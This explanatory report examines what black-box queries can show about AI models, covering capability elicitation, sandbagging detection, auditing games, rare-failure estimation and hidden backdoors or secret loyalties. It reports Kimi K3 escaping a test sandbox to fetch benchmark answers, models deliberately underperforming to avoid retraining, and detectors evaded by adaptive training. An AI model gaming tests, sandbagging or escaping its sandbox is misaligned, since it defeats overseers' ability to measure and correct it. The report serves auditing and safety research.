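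*China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that China's Foreign Ministry called the accusations unfounded and that four of the companies did not immediately respond to a request for comment. China's Commerce Ministry described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American companies also use, according to Chen and Li (2026) in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. Their article, in the state-owned Global Times, adds that the advisory offered no evidence. Researchers outside the dispute had made a similar complaint in July about the earlier claims against Kimi K3, Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

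The denial partly addresses a different question from the accusation, because whether distillation is normal practice has no bearing on whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers. Account records, if genuine, can show that somebody collected those answers in bulk. To conclude that Kimi K3 was trained on them, an investigator must also link the accounts to Moonshot and show that the answers were used for training rather than, say, to compare rival products.

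An outsider can query both models and look for similarities, but these have other possible causes:

| Possible cause of similar answers | What would help to rule it out |
|---|---|
| Both developers trained on the same web pages | A control model with the same web data but without the teacher's answers |
| The web pages themselves contain the teacher's answers | Similarity on subjects where nobody has published such answers |
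| Both models descend from the same open model | A test of descent |
| The developer bought conversations from a third party | Purchase records |

The two Pythia models agreed on 80% of outputs although neither had learned from the other, which shows how strong the first effect can be. Shared web text may also be why a model calls itself Claude. To know how much similarity to expect without distillation, an auditor would need the control model in the first row, and only the accused developer could readily train one. The same obstacle makes membership inference unreliable. The last row is a case of distillation in which the developer sends no requests to the teacher's API. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, describes such purchases as harder to stop than direct querying.

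A provider could get better evidence by randomising its answers in advance, as a publisher does with planted strings. The agencies already recommend subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers, though their aim is to make the data less useful. Suppose that the provider prepares 20 questions with two equally good answers each, tosses a coin to choose one answer per question, and gives the chosen answers only to the suspicious accounts. It later asks the suspected model the same questions. If the model has not learned from those answers, each of its preferences matches the coin with probability one half. At least 17 matches out of 20 would then occur by chance with probability

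(1,140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.0013.

Web data that both models were trained on could not explain such a result, because it contains no information about the coin tosses. The developer might still have got the answers through a reseller, so the test would show that distillation occurred but not who sent the requests. The test also requires control over the teacher's answers, which an outside auditor doesn't have.

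## Can queries establish how capable a model is?

An auditor can test what a model does without knowing how the developer trained it. These tests can show that the deployed system is able to solve a task, at least in the tested setting, but they cannot show that it is unable to. A failure shows only that the prompt, tools and number of attempts the auditor used did not produce a solution.

Elicitation is everything a tester does to bring out a model's best performance, such as rewording the prompt, supplying worked examples, adding tools or trying again. Let s(e) be the success rate on a task under elicitation e. The system's capability on that task is the highest rate that any elicitation in a permitted set E achieves,

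C = max s(e), taken over all e in E.

A test that uses one elicitation method e₀ estimates the score s(e₀), which cannot exceed the model's capability C. Apart from sampling error, even a badly designed test therefore gives a lower bound on capability. An upper bound also requires assuming that no other method in E would beat e₀ by more than some margin.

A customer who wants to know whether a model can summarise contracts needs only the lower bound, but a regulator who wants assurance that it cannot help anyone make a nerve agent needs an upper bound. If E includes further training, C is no longer identifiable through the API, because two models could answer every prompt the same way and still differ in how much chemistry they would learn from a few hundred examples.

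Successes also need checking, because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer or remember it from training. Constantin (2026) mentions in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the earlier model Kimi K3 escaped a test sandbox to find a benchmark's answers online. A high score obtained that way demonstrates a capability, but not the one the benchmark was designed to measure.

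### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model writes a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 2% of its attempts at a certain task. If the attempts are independent, n of them all fail with probability

(1 − 0.02)^n.

If a model succeeds at a task in 2% of independent attempts, a tester who tries ten times has an 82% chance of seeing only failures, and so will usually record that the model cannot do the task. Somebody who tries 200 times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

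The tester can reverse the calculation to find which success rates a run of failures rules out. At the 95% confidence level, ten failures in a row rule out success rates above 26%, and 200 rule out rates above about 1.5%. These limits apply only to the elicitation the tester used, and the model could succeed much more often with another prompt.

A low success rate is more dangerous when the user can check the model's answers. An attacker can run each exploit and see whether it works, so one success in 200 is enough. Someone who asks for a chemical synthesis 200 times and cannot check the answers may receive four good recipes without knowing which ones they are.

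As with refusal rates, an average over many tasks can hide very different patterns. With 200 attempts at each of 100 tasks, a model that solves every task 2% of the time would solve about 98 of them at least once. A model that always solves two of the tasks and never solves the others has the same average, but would solve only those two. A tester who makes a single attempt at each task cannot distinguish these models, but repeating long tasks is expensive. One full run of GPT-6 Astra on the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 cost between $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings.

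### ARC-AGI-3 and the test set-up

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, all of which humans can solve. ARC Prize, which runs it, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%. Faisal (2026) points out in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra achieved this only with a special set-up. With the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

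The two set-ups differ in the harness, the software that presents the games to the model and carries out its moves. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and requires the model to record anything it will need later in visible notes. The adapted harness uses features of the developer's own API to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

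ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the preceding model, GPT-6 Astra, rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum on the standard harness. On the adapted harness, it scored between 98.0% and 99.9% at every setting in that range. The best adapted run also cost less than the best standard run, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a tester cannot assume that a more expensive test comes closer to the model's limit.

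The dispute over these set-ups began with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in July on the official harness. That harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that when the company kept the reasoning and condensed old context, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up without provider-specific settings keeps comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

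A common harness is the right choice for ranking models but a poor one for judging what a model could do if the user were free to choose the settings. An auditor who had taken the July score as a measure of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability would have underestimated it by a factor of at least three, even though nobody had deceived anyone. ARC Prize now reports scores for the two conditions separately. The score of 100% is still only a lower bound on the model's ability, because the test has no harder games that could show the model's limit.

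### A claim of removed capability

In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and announced that it had reduced the model's hacking ability. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains how. Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as training progressed, although nobody had set out to teach it to. The company removed security-related data at two stages of training but kept the general programming tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain control of the program.

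| Model | Flaws exploited |
|---|---|
| Version trained without the data removal | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The first two rows are good evidence that the removal had an effect, since the test and the number of attempts were the same. They do not establish an upper limit on what the released model can do. If all the tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, 81% within three attempts would mean 42.5% per attempt, and six attempts would give 96%. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller, but a few more attempts might well recover the 9.5 points lost after the removal.

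An outside auditor could not have made the comparison, because only Moonshot had the version in the first row. Through the API, the auditor could compare the new model with Kimi K3 and would find that hacking ability had more than doubled.

A model may score lower after such an intervention because it lacks the knowledge, needs a different prompt to use what it knows, or declines some of the tasks. Moonshot withheld training data, which makes a real loss more plausible than if it had trained the finished model to fail. But Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever K3 had learned about hacking may still be in the weights. Moonshot also planned to publish those weights by November 4, after which anyone could try to train the skill back in. K3's base model went from 33.3% to 90.5% with more training, which suggests how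 much training can add.

### Deliberate underperformance

The argument so far assumes that a model does as well as the set-up allows, but a model may sandbag, which means deliberately underperforming on an evaluation. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail tests of dangerous capabilities, and a careless one could cause the same behaviour by accident, for instance with a shallow attempt to make the model forget something. A model could also underperform without being trained to, if it inferred that a high score would lead to restrictions or retraining.

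In that last case the model has to recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which frontier models behaved differently under evaluation and adjusted their performance to resemble weaker systems. The problem can therefore arise even if the provider treats the auditor like any other customer.

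An auditor can tell from a refusal that the model withheld something, but can't tell from a wrong answer whether the model could have done better. *Propensities Please* (2026) points out that sandbagging is underperformance relative to a capability that may be unknown. Its experiment avoids this problem by using harmless questions that the model has already answered correctly, so any drop in performance is from a known level. The researchers tell the model that the questions stand in for a test of dangerous capabilities, and that a high score would lead to its modification. This measures whether the model is inclined to underperform, but not whether it did so on an earlier test.

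On multiple-choice tests, queries can occasionally prove that a model is concealing knowledge. A model that knows nothing gets about 25 of 100 four-option questions right by guessing, and the chance of 15 or fewer is about 1%. A score far below 15 means the model can identify the right answers and is avoiding them. But a model can also underperform in other ways. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites work by Cacioli in which small models, told to underperform, favoured certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct option. The paper proposes a detection signal based on reordering the options, but warns against relying on it alone.

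### The UK auditing games

The best evidence on whether testers can detect underperformance comes from Taylor and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and their partners. A red team prepared five models. Some underperformed unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the red team verify that these models still had the ability. The others performed normally. A blue team of three or four people had to identify the underperforming models.

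In a trial game with simple models, the blue team had 40 person-hours and used only transcripts and prompts. It caught one of the two underperforming models by reading that model's answers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused none of the benign ones. The red team had made only a token effort to hide anything.

For the final game, the red team trained two versions of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to imitate the answers of one with 8 billion. One of them, Cedar, underperformed on many tasks. The other, Oak, did so only on hacking exercises. The red team also gave some of the models odd but harmless habits, such as double negatives or sudden changes of language, to attract suspicion. The blue team's final probabilities that each model was underperforming were as follows:

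| Model | Actually underperforming | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

After 160 person-hours without fine-tuning, the blue team was right about one model in five. It recommended only Cedar for deployment. The team's percentages probably exaggerate its confidence, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for an accusation to count as correct, but its ranking of the models was also wrong.

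Much of the error came from prompting. The blue team tried worked examples and sixteen other system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting a sudden improvement to reveal hidden ability. But benign models often improved at least as much as the underperforming ones, and different models responded to different prompts. Cedar improved less than two of the benign models did. Reading transcripts was no more reliable. Yew was the 8-billion-parameter Llama with extra layers that did nothing, but the testers found its mistakes suspicious because they expected a model of its apparent size to do better.

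The blue team had the weights as well as API access, and it looked for signs of deception using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes correctly flagged Cedar, but they also reacted to double negatives, and the team did not trust them enough to act on them. Since the team based its verdicts mainly on prompts and transcripts, a team with only API access would probably have done no better.

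A detector can also fail because the model has been trained to evade it. In *Stress-Testing Sandbagging Detection Under Adaptive Attack*, Soopal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built small models that fail mathematics problems when the prompt mentions an external audit. A classifier that used features of the answers, such as length and hedging phrases, at first separated audited from ordinary answers with an AUC of 0.978. After two rounds of retraining against the classifier, the AUC was 0.560, close to guessing, while accuracy still fell from 42.5% to 2.5% when the prompt mentioned the audit. An auditor who knew which phrase to vary could see that drop without the classifier, but one who didn't would see only a model that is bad at mathematics. Soopal and colleagues regard C³, which looks for inconsistent answers to paraphrased questions, as the strongest current black-box detector, but they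 did not test it.

### What fine-tuning added

In the second phase, Taylor and colleagues gave the blue team 80 more person-hours and permission to train the models. The team repeatedly trained each model on one correct solution to a task, then measured its improvement on the rest of that test. Cedar's scores rose sharply, and the team changed its mind about that model. The team also became less suspicious of Maple, whose scores had barely moved.

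The team still reached only two correct verdicts out of five, partly because it lacked time. It never trained Oak on the hacking exercises. When the researchers did so after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. Training can therefore recover hidden ability and add new ability at once, so it is better for finding out what a model can do than for proving that the model was hiding something. Training also raised Baobab's score on a set of difficult science questions by 10 points, although Baobab was hiding nothing. On noughts and crosses, most models approached a perfect score after training because the opponent always played the same way and they could repeat the winning moves from the example.

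The choice of training examples also matters. Training on other kinds of task did not help with a model that underperformed selectively, as Oak did. Soopal and colleagues trained one of their models on 50 correct solutions to problems that did not mention an audit. Its accuracy on problems that did mention one fell from 4% to 1%. An auditor who doesn't know what triggers the underperformance may train the model in the wrong conditions and find nothing.

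A large improvement after training on one example matters to the regulator whatever its cause, because someone who stole the model, or a customer with fine-tuning access, could produce the same improvement. Taylor and colleagues advise developers to train on examples from the test itself before relying on a score, which an auditor who can only send prompts cannot do.

### How far better testing narrows the gap

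Defenders of capability testing can reply that few real models are like Cedar, which a skilled team had designed to fool the testers. If scores stop rising after an auditor has tried several harnesses, good tools and hundreds of attempts, the model is less likely to have much undiscovered ability. It is also less likely if different tests agree, since accidental faults in a set-up seldom lower all their scores equally.

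Statisticians have a way to combine such tests. In item response theory, which comes from educational testing, each task has a difficulty b and each model an ability θ, and in the simplest version the probability of success is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b))).

In the simplest form of item response theory, a model of ability 1 solves tasks of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and tasks of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time. A model that solved the hard tasks and failed the easy ones would stand out. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026), a joint British and American assessment, used an approach inspired by this theory to combine results from several benchmarks. NIST explains that Kimi K3's estimate had a wider confidence interval than the other models' estimates because it came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

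More benchmarks would shrink that interval, but it covers only the uncertainty from using a limited number of tasks. If the same unsuitable harness lowers every score, the interval will be narrow but centred on the wrong value. A consistent pattern of scores also does not rule out deliberate underperformance. Cedar had a plausible profile across tasks because it copied a real weaker model. Soopal and colleagues tried a check that compares accuracy on easy, medium and hard questions with the pattern expected of a weaker model. It did not flag their model, which failed almost everything at every level.

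A tester can at least measure how well the elicitation methods work. Before the audit, the tester can apply them to models with a known hidden ability, like those from the auditing games, and record how much of it the methods recover. A regulator could then add a safety margin to the audited score. The margin would be hard to choose, because models trained to hide an ability behind a password may be easier to unlock than models that underperform without such training. Elicitation can also miss a lot of ability that a model isn't hiding. At low reasoning effort, changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 80 points.

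## Can queries rule out rare or deliberately hidden behaviour?

One success in a capability test shows that the system can do the task, whereas in a safety test the auditor hopes to see no harmful answers. If the regulator sends 3,000 prompts and gets no harmful answer, the value of that result depends on whether such answers occur by chance or somebody has arranged for them to appear only under a condition that the regulator doesn't know.

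### The rule of three

Take chance first. A run of clean answers limits the failure rate in the same way that a run of failed attempts limits a success rate. If the system fails on a random request with probability p, independently each time, the auditor sets the chance of n clean answers, (1 − p)^n, equal to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = −ln 20 ≈ −3.00. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

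p ≈ 3/n.

Under the rule of three, n queries without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence. The exact limit is slightly lower, at 1 − 0.05^(1/n). *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a paper on evaluation protocols, gives exact limits of 13.9% for no events in 20 trials and 5.4% for none in 54, compared with 15% and 5.6% under the rule. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a more conservative two-sided interval, which reserves half of the 5% error probability for the lower limit and so raises the upper limit to about 3.7/n.

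For the regulator's 3,000 prompts, the limit is 0.1%, which allows 10,000 failures a day on a service with ten million daily requests.

| Clean queries | Failure rates ruled out | Failures a day still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | Above 0.001% | 100 |
| 30 million | Above 0.00001% | 1 |

The last row requires as many queries as the service receives in three days. A single failure in 3,000 queries raises the limit to about 4.7/n, or 0.16%, and proves that the rate is not zero.

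### Which requests the limit covers

The limit applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose one customer request in a million concerns nerve agents. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of containing one, so a system that answers every such question would almost certainly pass. The regulator can instead draw 3,000 prompts from a large collection of questions about nerve agents. That gives a limit for prompts drawn at random from the collection, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. If one wording in 10,000 works, the attacker can search for it and then use it every time.

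Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes further conditions from the engineering of reliable software. The trials must be independent, the judge of the answers accurate and the version fixed. Breaking any of them weakens the regulator's 0.1%:

- If the 3,000 prompts are ten paraphrases each of 300 questions, and the system treats paraphrases alike, the limit is closer to 1%.
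- If the judge misses half of the harmful answers, the limit doubles to 0.2%.
- If the provider updates the model after 2,000 queries, only 1,000 apply to the new version, and its limit is 0.3%.

Sampling settings can also affect whether queries reveal rare behaviour. Nazeri and colleagues sent one prompt repeatedly to the same model and got no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

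A test designed to provoke failures has the opposite weakness, because it can find many failures without showing how often they occur in use. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years. Repairing a hundred such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. This reasoning suits the customer, who cares about ordinary use, but it is less reassuring to the regulator because an attacker can deliberately trigger a fault that would rarely cause a failure otherwise.

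Developers can get close to the right distribution by replaying real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the last answer and had a new model write a replacement. For GPT-5.4, they set the threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of conversations, the rate the rule of three gives for 100,000 conversations with no such misbehaviour. Their forecasts for known kinds of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, though the worst was too low by a factor of 21.

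Outsiders can run a less accurate version with public data. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using OpenAI's recent data. Neither version can reliably detect very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million.

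### Estimating rarer failures

An auditor who knows where failures cluster can sample there more often and correct for the oversampling afterwards. Suppose long arithmetic problems make up 1% of requests, and the system fails on 2% of them and nowhere else. The overall failure rate is 0.02%, so 1,000 random requests would probably contain no failures. A sample of 1,000 long arithmetic problems would contain about 20, and multiplying their 2% failure rate by their 1% share of requests gives the overall rate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) describes a method that learns which inputs are prone to failure. The method estimated error rates between 0.1% and 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%.

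Another approach reaches a rare event in stages. RareTrap, which Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) present in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, needs only prompts and responses. One test asked how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at high reasoning effort, would generate at least 20,000 tokens in reply to a random string of about 40 tokens. The researchers sent 1,000 such strings and kept the tenth with the longest responses, all above 878 tokens. They altered these strings to obtain a new set that also exceeded 878 tokens, again kept the top tenth, and repeated the step once more. In the final set, about a third of the responses reached 20,000 tokens. The estimate is therefore

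0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 ≈ 0.00034.

This took 3,700 queries. The same number of independent random strings would have produced only one or two such responses, too few for a useful estimate.

The result describes random strings, which few customers send, and Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of them at the start. Using a different small model to help generate the strings changed the estimates for some open models by up to a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore use the probabilities to compare models, not as rates in real use. The staged search also requires a quantity that rises as the model gets closer to the failure. Response length is one such quantity, but many harmful behaviours have no such intermediate stages.

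A third approach extrapolates. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure for each test prompt the probability that it draws out a harmful answer. Let Q(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. They assume that for large n

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k),

where C and k are constants fitted to the ten most dangerous test prompts. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −log Q by the same factor. If Q is 10⁻⁸ for 100 prompts and 10⁻⁶ for 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a quarter each time. The forecast is 10⁻⁴·⁵ for 10,000 prompts and about 10⁻³·⁴, or one in 2,400, for 100,000. When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse came within a factor of ten.

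The forecast assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It also starts from very small probabilities, which the researchers mostly read from log-probabilities. With text alone, they had to estimate these probabilities by sampling 100 or more answers to each of 10,000 prompts.

Most other methods need still more access, which an API customer does not have. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, described the problem early on and compared solutions on small models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and reweights the results. Two other methods from 2026 use the model's internal representations to guide the search. Liu, Didier and colleagues, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event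 Estimation in Language Models*, continue the half-finished answers that look most likely to turn harmful. Parulekar and Liu, in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, search the space of activations directly.

### A trigger that nobody can guess

All of these estimates treat failures as accidents. A backdoor is behaviour that somebody has tied to a trigger, and its designer can make the trigger as improbable as they like. If it is a particular sequence of four tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are

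100,000⁴ = 10²⁰

possibilities. At a thousand queries a second, trying them all would take about three billion years. Near misses need not give any hint, as with the combination lock, so a staged search has nothing to climb. The rule of three remains correct here but is of no help. Three million clean random queries show that fewer than one input in a million sets off the backdoor, and the true share may be one in 10²⁰.

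A real trigger, such as a date or a company's name, might be far easier to guess. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest developer can use cryptography to hide a backdoor in any classifier so that no efficient black-box test will find it.

The paper's construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which a private key produces a signature for any message and a public key checks whether a signature is valid. In outline, the backdoored classifier reads one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and otherwise it gives the original classifier's answer. In the paper's example, a bank outsources the training of a loan classifier. The trainer could later sell applicants a service that changes a few digits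 of the requested amount so that the classifier approves the loan.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an auditor could efficiently find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree. The two classifiers disagree only when the input contains a valid signature, so the auditor would have forged a signature without the private key. If forgery is infeasible, so is finding such an input, even for an auditor who can also query the original classifier. Someone who has seen a few inputs that trigger the backdoor still can't make new ones.

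The theorem therefore assumes that nobody can forge signatures efficiently, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. The limit on efficiency is necessary because an auditor with unlimited time could try every signature.

Goldwasser and colleagues write about classifiers, but their argument also applies to a language model's API, where the attack is simpler. A provider could check for signatures with a few lines of ordinary code in the router instead of building the check into a neural network. The router would send every unsigned prompt to the honest model and could send signed prompts to a different one.

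Inspecting the weights would reveal nothing about such a router, and for one type of model it fails even when the backdoor is in the weights. The paper's second construction concerns classifiers built on random Fourier features, which multiply the input x by a random matrix G and take cosines,

cos(2π(Gx + b)).

The attacker draws the matrix G from a distribution that looks like ordinary random noise but has a hidden regularity. Adding a secret vector to the input x changes every entry of Gx by almost exactly a whole number plus one half. This flips the sign of each cosine, which flips the classifier's decision. If certain lattice problems are as hard as assumed, no efficient test can tell this matrix from one drawn from ordinary random noise. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built this backdoor with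 two standard Python libraries, and their statistical tests found no difference from clean models. Commercial language models do not use this design, and the proof does not extend to them.

Both theorems show what a deliberate designer can achieve, not that backdoors are common or always this well hidden. A backdoor learned from training examples isn't protected by cryptography, and the model may learn the trigger imprecisely. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained a model to produce a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase. Early in training, it also produced that sentence after up to 21% of inputs without the phrase, so a few dozen queries of the right kind would have exposed it. With more training the rate fell to 1%, and finding a case would take about 300 queries.

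### A secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger's study mainly examines a behaviour with a looser trigger. They trained three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to secretly favour one politician. If a user showed extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models were trained to encourage the user to act on them, and otherwise to behave like normal assistants. The training succeeded at every size. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, at most one in 40 that resembled these without meeting it, and at most one in 100 that concerned a different politician.

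The researchers then audited the models at five levels of knowledge. At the first level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the second, that they can have secret loyalties. The third level adds the kind of conversation that activates the behaviour, the fourth adds the politician's name instead, and the fifth adds both. For each model and level, the researchers applied five techniques. Each technique used ten handwritten prompts, sampled three times each, for a total of 30 completions.

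At the first three levels, no technique detected anything in any model. Detection was still rare when the auditor knew the politician:

| Technique, with the politician known | 1.5B | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct questions | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Writing the start of its private notes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Raw text instead of a chat | 3% | 0% | 13% |
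| Letting the model write the user's messages too | 10% | 0% | 7% |

Finding no detections in 30 completions rules out only detection rates above about 10%. A technique that works 5% of the time would still fail all 30 times in about one audit out of five. Pooling the five techniques and the first three levels gives 450 completions per model and lowers the limit to 0.7%, but that limit is too optimistic because each prompt accounts for three completions. The study shows that these prompts rarely work, but a persistent auditor with thousands of varied prompts might do better.

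Petri, an open-source automated auditor in which one language model holds long test conversations with another, also failed to activate the behaviour at the lower levels. When told both the politician and the condition, it activated the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the three models. This result needs a control, because the untrained 1.5B model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations.

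Repeating the test with other politicians' names is a useful control. When the politician and the condition were both known, the five handwritten techniques elicited loyal behaviour from the 7B model in 18% of completions for the right politician and in 4% to 8% for four others. An auditor who knew neither could try every combination, but testing 500 politicians under 20 conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would take 200,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger consider such a search too expensive unless the auditor can first narrow the list. Inspecting the training data worked better, but an API customer doesn't have that data.

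### Auditing games and automated investigators

Auditors have done better against hidden objectives that affect more of a model's behaviour. In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model that secretly pursued high scores from its training process instead of the intended task. Three teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Asking the model directly failed under realistic conditions, but tools that break activations into interpretable features could recover the objective. The game shows that skilled people can find a planted objective, but it doesn't show that they could do so through an API.

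Games with human teams are slow, and a team cannot replay one after learning the answer. *AuditBench* replaces the team with an automated investigator, a Claude Haiku 4.5 agent. It provides 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours and trained not to confess. After each investigation the agent makes ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right.

| Tools available in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
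|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Three special ways of prompting, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Writing the start of the answer, with a second model supplying varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, likewise | 53.2% |
| Raw text instead of a chat, likewise | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations held by Petri | 30.9% |
| Altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

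The three best tools need no access to weights. They succeed partly because training can leave traces of the trigger in what a model writes. Some of the models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treated everybody else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting with them. When a tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models. A signature-based backdoor would leave no such trace of its trigger in the model's writing.

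The best tools in the table require an endpoint that lets the auditor write the start of an answer or bypass the chat format. If a commercial API accepts only ordinary messages, the 35.5% row applies. The results also varied with how the models had acquired their behaviour. The average success rate was 22.2% for models trained on example conversations and then strongly trained against confessing. With these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and interpretability tools did not help either.

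Unlike real auditors, the agent also knew that every model had a planted behaviour. The benchmark includes no models without one, so it cannot be used to measure the false-alarm rate. An investigator that always produces ten suspicions may help decide what to test next, but the regulator could not treat its suspicions as findings.

Visible reasoning is another source of evidence that a commercial API may withhold. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits in which an agent could read the reasoning of models with planted biases. The black-box audits succeeded more often on models that explicitly mentioned the bias more often in their reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. This is encouraging for auditors of models that return their reasoning tokens, but less so for those who see only a summary or whose target has learned not to mention the bias.

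### Checking inputs one at a time

Even if an auditor cannot find the trigger in advance, a user of the model can watch for signs of it in live traffic. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, propose a check for language models that sort texts into categories and give a short explanation. A typical backdoor changes the label without producing an explanation that fits the text. Suppose a review reads "The plot drags and the acting is wooden", followed by a trigger word, and the model labels it positive because "the reviewer loved the charming story". None of the important words in that explanation occur in the review.

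The Groundedness Drift score is one minus the larger of two word-overlap measures, one of which is the share of the explanation's content words that also occur in the input. The user computes the score for 256 clean examples and sets a threshold that about 5% of them exceed. Later inputs that score above the threshold go to a human reviewer.

Liu and Zou tried this on two 7-billion-parameter models, with five sets of texts and four kinds of backdoor. At least 98.7% of the attacks succeeded without the check, which reduced the success rate to 2% or less in 37 of the 40 combinations. The three exceptions all came from one model sorting news articles, and in the worst case half of the attacks still succeeded. The check sent at most 3.7% of clean inputs to review, but 3.7% would be 370,000 a day on a service with ten million daily requests.

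These attackers did not know about the check. When the researchers also trained the model to give plausible explanations for its false labels, between 69% and 92% of attacks succeeded, even with a looser threshold that sent 10% of clean inputs to review. A more elaborate version, which asks the model for quotations and tests whether those quotations alone support the label, reduced the success rate to between 46% and 63%. This version relies on the compromised model to check itself, and the model can quote the trigger sentence as evidence.

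Groundedness Drift protects someone who runs a classifier and sees every input, but a regulator can't use it to find out whether the model has a backdoor, because the score gives no warning until someone sends the trigger.

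## What if the provider adapts to the audit or changes the model afterwards?

Whoever builds a backdoor chooses its trigger before the audit starts, but a provider can also react to the audit itself. It can recognise the auditor's queries and answer them differently, or pass the audit and then change the model in ways that the recorded answers do not reveal. Honest providers also update their models, so their audits can describe a model that has since been replaced or changed.

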